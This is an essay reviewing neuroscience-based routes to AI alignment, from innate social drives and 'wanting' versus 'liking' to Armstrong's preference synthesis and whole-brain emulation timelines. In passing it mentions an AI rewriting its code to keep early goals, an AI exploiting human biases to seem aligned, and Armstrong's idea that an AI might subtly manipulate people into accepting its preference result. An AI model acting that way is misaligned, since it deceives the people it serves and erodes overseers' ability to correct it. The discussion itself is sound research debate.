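A loving home brings out kindness in a child because the child already has drives that respond to it. People sometimes suggest raising an AI in a loving family, but *Two paths forward* points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end in serious injury. Jilk and colleagues (2017) proposed giving an AI reverse-engineered human instincts before raising it in a family, which Byrnes finds much more reasonable.

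He suspects that upbringing matters less than parents hope. Grown children who move to a distant city often drop the habits they learned at home, and an AI that keeps learning would also adapt to wherever it ended up. But children who grow up in very different cultures form different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect can do lasting damage. An AI's upbringing could also matter more than a person's, because the AI might act irreversibly, or rewrite its own code to preserve its early goals, before later experience could correct them.

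### Millidge's rival account

Millidge also has a different view of where values come from. He thinks they are mainly verbal concepts that people absorb from language and culture, and that the cortex stores them as webs of association. Innate drives only loosely affect which concepts feel good or bad. Once people have food, water and shelter, strong innate rewards become rare, and people guide themselves largely by reasoning in words about what they ought to do. This would explain why a conversation or a book can change someone's values without changing their drives.

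If Millidge is right, copying the drives would capture only a small part of human values. Much of the rest would be in the text that language models already learn from, although a model could learn what people value without valuing it.

Byrnes agrees that culture supplies much of the content of values, but thinks that approval determines which parts people adopt. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, although they hear plenty from both. He also argues that a learned desire soon fades unless it keeps predicting some reward. For example, he says MuZero, a game-playing AI, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. That shows that such a learner needs some reward, but not that the reward has to be social.

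People who seem to lack sympathy and guilt are better evidence for Byrnes's view. They grow up with the same language and stories as everyone else, so culture alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce these feelings. But Millidge also gives innate drives some role, and nobody has measured how large that role is.

### Language models are a different kind of system

Byrnes designed his plan for an AI that learns mainly from reward, whereas language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. He argues that this imitation has made them fairly cooperative, but that it won't do the same for a brain-like AGI. He has also guessed that language models will stop improving before they can run the world without people. At the end of 2025 he admitted that they were still improving, and they have continued to improve since.

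If AI based on language models reaches human-level intelligence, the kind of system the plan was designed for may never be built. Parts of the plan could still be useful, because companies also train language models with rewards, and an AI that seeks approval can become a flatterer whatever its design. But the proposed circuit needs thought assessors, a learning switch and constant rewards throughout the AI's life, and a standard language model has none of these.

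### How to test the theory

Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how brains learn from rewards and almost none on what the brain's reward function is. To find the social attention reflex, he would start with one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, trace the cells it signals, and study them one at a time. His best guess is that the reflex is somewhere in the hypothalamus. A complete mouse connectome would make the search much faster by showing every candidate at once.

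Researchers could then silence the candidate cells. If they silenced the right ones, a mouse should still fear its own pain but become indifferent to a companion's. They could also look for two groups of cells that inhibit each other, one for friends and one for enemies, like the neurons that control hunger and fullness. Activating the "enemy" group should make a mouse treat a familiar companion as a rival.

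The learning switch should also be testable. Experimenters could repeatedly show an animal a companion in distress, without anything bad ever happening to the animal itself. If its assessors were learning throughout, its reaction should fade because the distress had no consequences for it. Byrnes's theory predicts that much of the reaction would survive. The animal might learn to look away, however, so the experimenters would have to track where it was looking.

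Tests in people would have to be less direct. If arousal multiplies both social rewards, people whose bodies react weakly to others should tend to have less sympathy and less need for approval, but normal hunger. Byrnes also guesses that thrill-seekers, who tend to have low arousal, care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. He calls this a weak prediction and hasn't checked it.

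## Which parts of the decision architecture would count as a person's values?

Suppose neuroscientists had a complete and correct account of how one man's brain forms beliefs, goals and choices. He has smoked for 30 years, craves cigarettes, gets little pleasure from most of them and has resolved to quit. An AI meant to serve him would still have to decide which of these facts reflect his values.

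| Part of the architecture | What researchers might find | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | His dopamine neurons respond strongly to the sight of his lighter | Smoking |
| Habit | He lights up after lunch without deciding to | Smoking after lunch |
| Craving | His urge rises whenever he could smoke soon | Smoking now |
| Felt pleasure | He enjoys the first cigarette of the day and hardly notices the rest | One cigarette a day |
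| Plans | He has stopped keeping cigarettes at home | Making it harder to smoke |
| Considered judgement | He wants to be a non-smoker when his grandchild is born | Never smoking |

Real smokers show similar conflicts. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) retells a story from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was explaining to a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Craving also depends on opportunity. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches.

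### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argue that wanting and enjoying depend on different brain systems. They use "wanting", in quotation marks, for a dopamine-dependent urge that cues often trigger. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes this urge from ordinary wanting, which is based on goals and on beliefs about how to reach them. A smoker can "want" a cigarette and still want, in the ordinary sense, to quit. "Liking", also in quotation marks, is the immediate pleasure reaction to a reward, which may or may not be conscious.

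Some of the first evidence that liking a reward is separate from wanting it came from rats' facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and colleagues depleted 98–99% of the dopamine in some rats' striatum. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which also depletes dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting them.

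"Wanting" can also occur without any apparent pleasure. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) got rats to seek out an electrified metal rod. They used optogenetics so that a laser switched on neurons with one type of dopamine receptor in each rat's central amygdala whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod. In control rats, these neurons did not respond to the laser.

The control rats touched the rod about three times on the first day and mostly avoided it by the third. The other rats took 14 or 15 shocks a day. They climbed over a barrier to reach the rod, and they worked about twice as hard to hear a sound they associated with the shocks as to hear a safe one. When the researchers turned the laser off on the fourth day, these rats took about two shocks. They took about 12 when it came back on.

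The rats don't seem to have returned to the rod just for the laser stimulation. Some that never worked for the laser alone still kept returning to the rod. A harmless dummy rod that triggered the laser attracted them no more than it attracted the control rats. The stimulation doesn't seem to have removed the pain either, because the rats still flinched. Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have "wanted" the rod as an object, not the shocks.

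An AI that saw only these rats' behaviour might conclude that they valued the rod. Recordings of their brain activity might not correct that conclusion, because circuits that normally respond to rewards were active as the rats approached the rod. The attraction also seems to depend on what accompanies the stimulation. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) found that similar stimulation made rats pursue only sugar or only cocaine, depending on which one they received with it.

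"Wanting" and "liking" may rarely separate this far in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defends Edmund Rolls's theory that a single genetic specification of a goal makes an animal both work for the goal and enjoy getting it. This would be an efficient way for evolution to build a brain, and the rat experiments interfered with brains in ways they had not evolved to handle. But addictive drugs interfere with brains too. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were choosing equally between them, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

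### Following the reward signal or the pleasure

If the AI treated the smoker's dopamine response as his values, it would give him cigarettes. It might also leave lighters around his house, since seeing one increases that response.

The signal also depends on the state of his body. Stress can strengthen a smoker's cravings, much as rats' dopamine response to a food depends on whether they have just eaten it. Berridge describes a more extreme case, in which rats learned to associate a lever with a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and shrank from the lever whenever it appeared. Researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salt again. The experiment shows that a cue can go from repellent to attractive overnight, without any new experience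 of the reward. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that salt also tastes better to a rat in this state, so the experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking".

Felt pleasure is a more plausible guide. Berridge reports that a few "hedonic hotspots" in the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre, can double or triple "liking" reactions when researchers stimulate them with opioids or similar chemicals. Dopamine does not have this effect. If people have similar hotspots, an AI might be able to estimate how much the smoker enjoys each cigarette. It would probably advise him to quit, because he enjoys most cigarettes so little and a serious illness would deprive him of far more pleasure than quitting would.

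That is the right advice by his own standards, but it ignores some of his reasons. If a company invented a safe and delicious cigarette, an AI that considered only pleasure would advise him to smoke, even if he hated being dependent on anything. It could give him even more pleasure by stimulating his hotspots for the rest of his life. A hedonist, who believes that only pleasure is good for people, might accept this, but would still have to decide whether unnoticed pleasure counts. In another study Berridge describes, thirsty people who saw happy faces too briefly to be aware of them then drank more than people who had seen neutral faces, although their reported mood had not changed.

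### What he would endorse on reflection

The AI could instead try to work out what the smoker would endorse if he were calm and well informed. Ku's use of higher-order utility functions is a version of this idea. On this approach, he values quitting and his craving is an obstacle, as most people would expect.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI might find evidence of such judgements by assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and by giving more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. A resolution the smoker reached over several months would then count for more than a two-second decision to light a cigarette. They think this might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating preferences from mistakes, although it does so by adding a normative assumption.

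What people say on reflection isn't always reliable. Berridge reviews evidence that people who explain their feelings often construct a plausible story, and that thinking hard about a pleasure can distort or weaken it. The smoker may say he hates cigarettes because he thinks a sensible person would hate them. His judgement may also depend on when the AI asks. On Sunday evening he is certain he wants to quit, but at a party on Friday he sincerely thinks life is too short to worry about it.

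People can also reject too much when they reflect. A woman whose parents taught her that all pleasure is sinful might decide, after long, careful thought, to give up music. If the AI followed her judgement, it would help her give it up. If it overruled her, it would be using some other standard for what is good for her, and its designers would have to say what that standard is.

### Armstrong's synthesis

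In 2019, Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda that tries to use all of this evidence instead of picking one part of the mind. Its basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison within a person's own mental model of the world between two situations that differ in one respect. The smoker's partial preferences might include "I'd rather have a cigarette than not", "I'd rather climb the stairs without wheezing" and "I wish I didn't want these things". Armstrong acknowledges that calling these comparisons preferences is a normative assumption. But they are features of how the brain works, not of behaviour, so his earlier proof that behaviour can't reveal preferences doesn't rule them out.

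An AI would first have to find these preferences and estimate how strong each one is. The smoker isn't thinking about most of them at any given moment, so the AI would work out how he would respond to short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long conversation could give him new preferences.

The AI would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, weight them by strength and add them up. Higher-order preferences, such as his wish not to want cigarettes, would raise or lower the weights of other preferences. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the AI would work from the highest level down, updating its procedure after each level. The result would be a single utility function.

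A simplified calculation shows how this might work. Suppose the smoker's craving counts 6 in favour of a cigarette, and his concern for his health and his wish to be a non-smoker together count 5 against it. His wish not to crave cigarettes reduces the craving's weight to a fraction m of what it was. The total for smoking is then

6m − 5

which is positive if m is more than about 0.83. If the wish cuts the craving's weight by a tenth, the AI concludes that he should smoke, and if it cuts the weight in half, the AI concludes that he should quit. Armstrong says that a weak higher-order preference need not overrule a strong desire. A brain scan might show how strong both are, but it wouldn't show how much one should reduce the other. Armstrong would let people's own views about the procedure settle some of these questions, and hopes that the remaining choices won't matter much.

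The method handles mistaken beliefs well. If the man smokes only because he wrongly thinks it keeps him calm, the AI would keep his preference for being calm and drop his preference for smoking. It doesn't correct bad values in the same way, so a cruel person's utility function would still favor cruelty.

The smoker might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that when an AI tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably disagree, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving people in the process, and says the AI might even subtly manipulate them into accepting a result that seems safe. A commenter replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more.

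No one could check the result against the smoker's "actual" preferences either. Another commenter pointed out that once designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, they have nothing else to compare the answer with. Armstrong agreed, and said this is one reason he describes the process as synthesising preferences rather than learning them. He gave the agenda at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI.

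### From brain data to claims about welfare

Economists face a similar problem when they use brain data to decide which policies make people better off. Zhu (2025), in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, separates three things that are easy to confuse: a brain signal, the quantity it represents in a model of choice, and a standard for what is good for the person. The paper represents a smoker's conflict as

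U = λu_L + (1 − λ)u_S

where u_L is how much an action serves his long-term interests, u_S is how attractive it is right now, and λ is the weight he gives to the long term. Suppose a cigarette has u_L = −5 and u_S = 10. When λ is 0.8, U is −2 and he refuses it. If the sight of a lighter reduces λ to 0.5, U rises to 2.5 and he smokes.

Zhu argues that brain data can support a claim about welfare only under three conditions:

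- **The signal must measure what researchers think it measures.** It has to do so across many tasks and people, and other models must not explain it equally well. Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine signals, so an argument that depends on dopamine may fail here.
- **The data must distinguish between models that have different implications for welfare.** Perhaps the lighter makes the smoker neglect his interests. Or perhaps stress has changed his needs, and a cigarette really is worth more to him at that moment. If both models predict the same choices and brain activity, the data can't show whether he is making a mistake.
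- **Researchers must state and defend their standard of welfare.** The formula contains both long-term and short-term interests, but nothing in it makes the long-term ones more important.

For public policy, Zhu adds that officials must explain how they would use the data and whether it is legitimate to classify people by their brains.

The third condition differs from the others because better measurements can't satisfy it. Even if researchers recorded λ falling every time the smoker saw a lighter, they could call this a lapse only by assuming that the higher λ is the right one. That assumption is reasonable for a man of 50 who wants to see his grandchildren grow up, but less obviously so for a woman of 95 who enjoys a cigarette in the garden. Zhu similarly argues that brain data can't determine whether, in addiction treatment, quitting a drug completely is always better than using it in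 a controlled way.

### The case against a utility function

Armstrong's synthesis produces a utility function, and much other work on AI alignment assumes that people's values can be represented by one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these values often can't be. A utility function gives every outcome a score, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal, but some values may have no common scale.

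Suppose the smoker's oldest friendship consists mostly of cigarette breaks with a colleague. Quitting might give him three more years of life but end the friendship, and he can't say which he would choose. If the two options were exactly equal for him, an extra week of life from quitting would make him choose to quit, but it doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. They cite experiments suggesting that people have such gaps, so a utility function can only approximate their preferences.

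A utility function also leaves out people's reasons. If the smoker were offered a harmless nicotine inhaler, he should be happy to use it if he wants to quit for his health, but should refuse it if he wants to stop being dependent on a drug. An AI couldn't predict his choice just from his preference for quitting over smoking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards such as health and loyalty, then weighs these standards against one another where possible, and finally decides.

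They would also have an AI assistant follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone affected, instead of maximising the smoker's preferences. The assistant might remind him of his resolution but wouldn't secretly throw away his cigarettes. This seems sensible for an assistant, but negotiating the standards would raise many of the same disagreements about values, and tobacco companies would presumably want to take part.

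The best reply is that an AI needs some compact way to represent what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a long list of someone's comparisons would take up a lot of space and give little guidance in new situations, and that every alternative has limitations. Armstrong adds that utility functions are more likely to stay the same when an AI modifies itself, and are easier to transfer between situations.

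An AI could keep much of this advantage by using a range of utility functions instead of one. It would act when they all agreed and ask the smoker when they didn't. For example, if every function ranked a smoke-free hospital above a smoky one, the AI could choose the hospital without knowing how he weighs friendship against a longer life. However, it would sometimes have to wait for an answer, or act without one in an emergency.

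### What more data could settle

| Disagreement | What data could show | What would remain a moral choice |
|---|---|---|
| Why he smokes | Whether craving, habit or relief from withdrawal causes most of his smoking | Whether any of these is a reason to let him continue |
| Whether he enjoys it | How strong the pleasure is and whether he notices it | Whether a pleasure he rejects still counts |
| What he thinks is best | How his judgement changes with his mood | Which of his judgements has authority |
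| Friendship or a longer life | Whether he has a settled preference | Whether an AI may decide for him if he has none |

Scientists still disagree about the first row. According to one long-standing theory, people with addictions keep taking drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge reply that many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. They also doubt that habit explains addiction, because people often have to find ingenious ways to get drugs. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), they defend their own theory against researchers who think it doesn't apply to opioids. The outcome matters for the smoker, because an AI could relieve withdrawal with a nicotine patch, whereas cravings triggered by cues might persist long after he quit.

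Some questions have both a factual and a moral part. If recordings showed that the man's resolution came mostly from shame after his daughter criticised him, that would be a factual discovery about its cause. Whether the resolution is really his own would remain a moral question. Some people would say it isn't, while others would say that caring about his daughter's opinion is one of his deepest values. He could settle the matter himself, but the AI would still have to choose whether to ask him on Sunday evening or at the party on Friday, and his answer might differ.

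## Would the work be finished in time, and would it reduce risk?

All of these plans depend on neuroscience that doesn't exist yet, and AI is advancing quickly without it. By December 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of the research there, while nobody had emulated even a worm's brain.

### Two timetables

Max Schons, who led the 2025 review of brain emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues, expects a convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s and of a human brain by the late 2040s. He allows that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. In the LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), the user djbinder compares this estimate with their own forecast that AGI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. They also take Schons's forecast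 to be for a generic brain whose synapses don't change. Designers who wanted the nurse's judgement would need an emulation of her brain in particular, and it would have to be able to learn.

Some forecasts are more hopeful. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports that participants at a May 2024 workshop thought a high-fidelity human emulation might take about ten years. They also considered "low-fidelity" emulation, which trains a model on brain recordings and behaviour without copying all the wiring. The workshop's summary table gives seven years for a human version of this, but the group that examined the method in detail gave 20 years for a comprehensive one. Even the seven- and ten-year estimates, which point to 2031 and 2034, fall within the period when djbinder thinks AGI will probably arrive.

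### Why AGI would not produce an emulation overnight

AGI could speed up neuroscience, so djbinder also asks how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow.

| Step | Time | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments |
| Emulating a mouse and checking its behaviour | 2–4 months | Researchers must scan at least one mouse brain, and each correction takes weeks or months |
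| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

Each step depends on the one before, so the total is seven to 20 months. The mouse stage is hard to skip because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers later learned that they should have stained one more protein, they couldn't go back and stain it.

The first step is the least certain, because nobody knows how many measurements it would take. For each, researchers would grow a neuron, stimulate it, preserve it and read its chemical state. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. The memo suggests that a million might be enough if each type of neuron can be studied separately, and puts the number of types at 1,000 or fewer. But the Allen Institute's human atlas has 3,313 subclusters, so a million measurements would allow only about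 300 for each. Researchers have needed on the order of a hundred just to work out a simple timing rule for one type of synapse.

AGI might avoid much of the laboratory work by simulating synapses molecule by molecule. Each simulation now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the physical experiment, but better software could lower the cost. AGI might also find a way to make neurons mature faster, though djbinder assumes this is impossible.

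The scan could be faster or slower than the memo assumes. Finishing in three months would take about 64,000 fast microscopes, which someone would have to build while the biology was under way. Logan Collins told the workshop that X-rays and expanded tissue might make it possible to image a whole human brain in a year, using equipment that Rao prices at $10–20 million. The memo expresses scepticism about X-rays. Researchers have tried a related method only on samples tens of micrometres across, and at the speed of those scans a human brain would take millions of years.

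The checking stage looks too short for value learning. A few months with mice could reveal gross errors, but mice can't show whether a copied person's moral judgement would survive years of reflection. The memo estimates that an emulation could run at no more than about five times human speed and would cost around $40,000 an hour. At that rate, a century of reflection would take 20 years and cost about $7 billion.

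### What AI can speed up

AI has already transformed neuron tracing. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman expect it to enable sophisticated simulations and predictive models of neural circuits. It could also help researchers choose which experiments to run. It helps much less with physical steps, such as growing cells, staining tissue and watching animals.

Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". If half of a 20-year project is laboratory work that AI can't shorten, the project would still take ten years even if AI finished everything else instantly. AI research has fewer such steps, so the same tools will probably speed it up more.

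### Would a pause leave enough time?

If AI development continued while researchers built the first emulation, the emulation would arrive in a world with far more capable AI. For this reason, djbinder thinks emulation could reduce the risks of the transition only if governments had agreed to a moratorium. Early funding would then help if it got the emulation finished just before the moratorium collapsed. If the chance of collapse is h per month and the emulation takes T months, finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of success by about

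hΔ exp(−hT)

which is highest when h = 1/T. The memo assumes that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, for a gain of at most 0.9%, and settles on 0.3% as more realistic. It then multiplies this by a 1% chance that emulations are useful and a moratorium is in place, and by a ten-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time. The result is a reduction of about three in a million.

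These inputs are guesses, so the result is no more reliable than they are. If early work saved three months instead of 0.3, the benefit would be about ten times larger. The memo also leaves out uses after the transition, such as letting emulated people take part in a long reflection on humanity's future. For that purpose, it would matter much less if emulation arrived a few years after AGI, provided the world could still take their views into account.

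### Mapping drives instead of whole brains

Copying the drives behind kindness would require much less than copying a person. In a discussion of the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. But only some of them matter for social behaviour, and a wiring map would help researchers decide which to study first.

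Marblestone and Payne propose in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the US Congress spend $150 million over five years on mapping the brains of five animals: a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies, so comparing the maps might show how reward circuits differ between social and less social animals. The first complete mouse map is due at the end of the second year. If work started in January 2027, that map would be ready by the end of 2028 and all five by the end of 2031.

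This schedule fits the pace of AI much better, but it may be optimistic. Marblestone and Payne expect a map to cost about $30 million, less than a third of the $100 million that Asimov Press projects for a mouse. They also have a stake in the method. Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the protein barcodes, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio.

Researchers would then need to interpret the maps. Byrnes accepts that a connectome doesn't show which cells produce compassion, so experimenters would still have to switch candidate cells on and off. He also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. He hopes for a bare-bones human connectome by about 2040, or 2050 if funding or technology falls short, and thinks researchers might need years to digest it.

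A partial human map might come sooner. The human hypothalamus is roughly four cubic centimetres, about the volume of eight mouse brains, so mapping it would cost around $240 million at Marblestone and Payne's price. For fibres that arrive from the cortex and brainstem, the map would show only the ends, and researchers would probably have to do the tracing without barcodes. Even djbinder, who sees little use for emulation, agrees that neuroscience could yield useful findings about reward circuits long before anyone completes an emulation.

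### What the Foresight workshop concluded

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technology, hosted the 2024 workshop in Berkeley, California. About 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders discussed whether neurotechnology could advance fast enough to produce trustworthy human-like software before dangerous AGI arrived. They compared four main routes.

| Route | Hoped-for benefit | A risk the participants listed |
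|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation | A copy faithful enough to share human values | It may arrive after AGI |
| Low-fidelity emulation | Human-like minds that engineers can easily modify | The model may fail in unfamiliar situations |
| Enhancing human intelligence, including with brain-computer interfaces | Cleverer people have a better chance of solving alignment | They could also build unsafe AI faster |
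| AI with human social traits | An AI more likely to care about people | An AI might understand feelings without sharing them |

The participants proposed projects for each route but did not agree on exact timelines. The last project was the cheapest, at $1 million over three years. The participants also discussed building AI that works like the brain, and warned that the same research could lead to unaligned AGI sooner. The group was probably more hopeful than neuroscientists in general, since most of its members work on or fund these technologies. Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) advertises $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology aimed at safe AI, and a $1 million prize for low-fidelity emulation.

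### Would a copied person be trustworthy?

The workshop's boldest claim was that a sufficiently faithful emulation "solves alignment", because humans are aligned with humans. An emulation of a kind person would start with that person's values without anyone having to write them down. But according to the memo, slight errors in how the emulation's synapses change might produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane. Developers can also inspect and test a language model far more thoroughly than they can a person.

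A perfect copy might not stay trustworthy either. At the workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford said that emulations could face natural selection. If some copied themselves more than others, their values would become more common whether or not they were good for people. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* wrote that emulations able to enhance themselves would be far more powerful than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

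An emulation might be more useful as something to study. In a comment on *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), one reader suggested that an AI could infer human values from an emulation that ran too slowly to be useful for anything else. *Neuroscience and Alignment* argues that brains could also provide a check on AI. An AI might exploit people's biases to persuade them that it shares their values, but successful predictions about how their brains work would be harder to fake.

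The memo replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text, and that researchers can interview people without killing them. This is a good argument against using emulations to learn what people commonly approve of. It is a weaker argument against using them to separate preferences from mistakes, because text and interview answers are also behaviour.

### How the research could do harm

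Anyone trying to copy a person would first have to solve many smaller problems, such as how neurons respond and how synapses change. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that AI companies could use these partial solutions long before anyone had a working copy. For example, once a team had emulated a mouse, others could use similar methods to build a vastly larger mouse cortex and train it with ordinary machine learning. The result might be extremely capable without having anything like human values. Since a project is much more likely to get partway than to finish, the essay concludes that emulation research is harmful by default.

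One commenter objected that AI companies are having no trouble improving their systems without help from neuroscience. The author replied that an emulation could rescue humanity only if it could do something that existing AI can't, and that in that case the project would have put that ability into a computer before the emulation was finished. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes that an emulated person will make themselves superintelligent and protect everyone else. It is weaker against using the nurse's judgement to define an AI's goal, because her judgement would be useful for being hers, even if the AI were much cleverer than she is. But building a copy of her that could learn would still require knowing how brains learn.

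The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, or four days at most. It finds just two major advances in deep learning that drew heavily on neuroscience, the idea of a neural network in 1958 and convolutional networks in 1989. An average like this is a poor guide to the effect of a rare discovery that changes the field. Emulation research may be most dangerous during a moratorium, when it would also be most useful. A discovery would matter more then because AI companies could not simply make their existing systems bigger, and the essay's author fears that emulation research would become a way of working on AGI under another name.

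### Which neuroscience should come first?

Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at emulating a person would probably do more harm than good, but he strongly supports mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks a map of the cortex mostly shows what a brain has learned rather than how it learned, much like the connection strengths in a trained neural network. But the wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem contains the drives themselves. Developers also don't need to know what makes people kind to build AGI, so competition won't lead them to find out.

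The order of discovery therefore matters. If neuroscientists understand the cortex first, developers could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. Byrnes thinks the field is heading that way, because nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions.

| Research | What it would help with | Likely danger |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for innate drives | Giving an AI human-like drives | Low |
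| Wiring of the cortex | Copying or reading a particular person | Disputed |
| How the cortex learns | An emulation that can learn | High |

This ranking favours copying drives over copying people, since an emulation able to reflect for years would need the most dangerous knowledge of the three. The ranking depends on whether drives can be studied separately from learning. The essay's author thinks research on reward functions is probably safe but won't solve alignment, partly because it avoids the core of how intelligence works. On this view, understanding values requires understanding how a mind keeps or changes them as it becomes more capable. Byrnes replies that each human generation hands over to the next without having solved that problem, and that a good disposition may be enough. The author answers that the next generation has human values because it is human, whereas an AI's designers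 would have to create those values in it.

The author also distrusts accepting slightly faster AI progress in exchange for safety research, because people have often made that trade and got little for it. Byrnes agrees that this has happened but would still judge each proposal on its merits. That seems right for the five-brain plan, which has a fixed budget and a narrow purpose, although its maps would also include the cortex.

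Schons began researching brain emulation mainly to limit the dangers of advanced AI. He hoped that AI models given human thought and behaviour directly from brains would act more in line with human values. He now writes in Asimov Press that he is "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development". He still wants emulations built, but puts more weight on other benefits, such as mental health research and the study of consciousness. He also hopes that scientists will use them to find computational methods that evolution has produced and apply them elsewhere, which is close to what critics of emulation fear.
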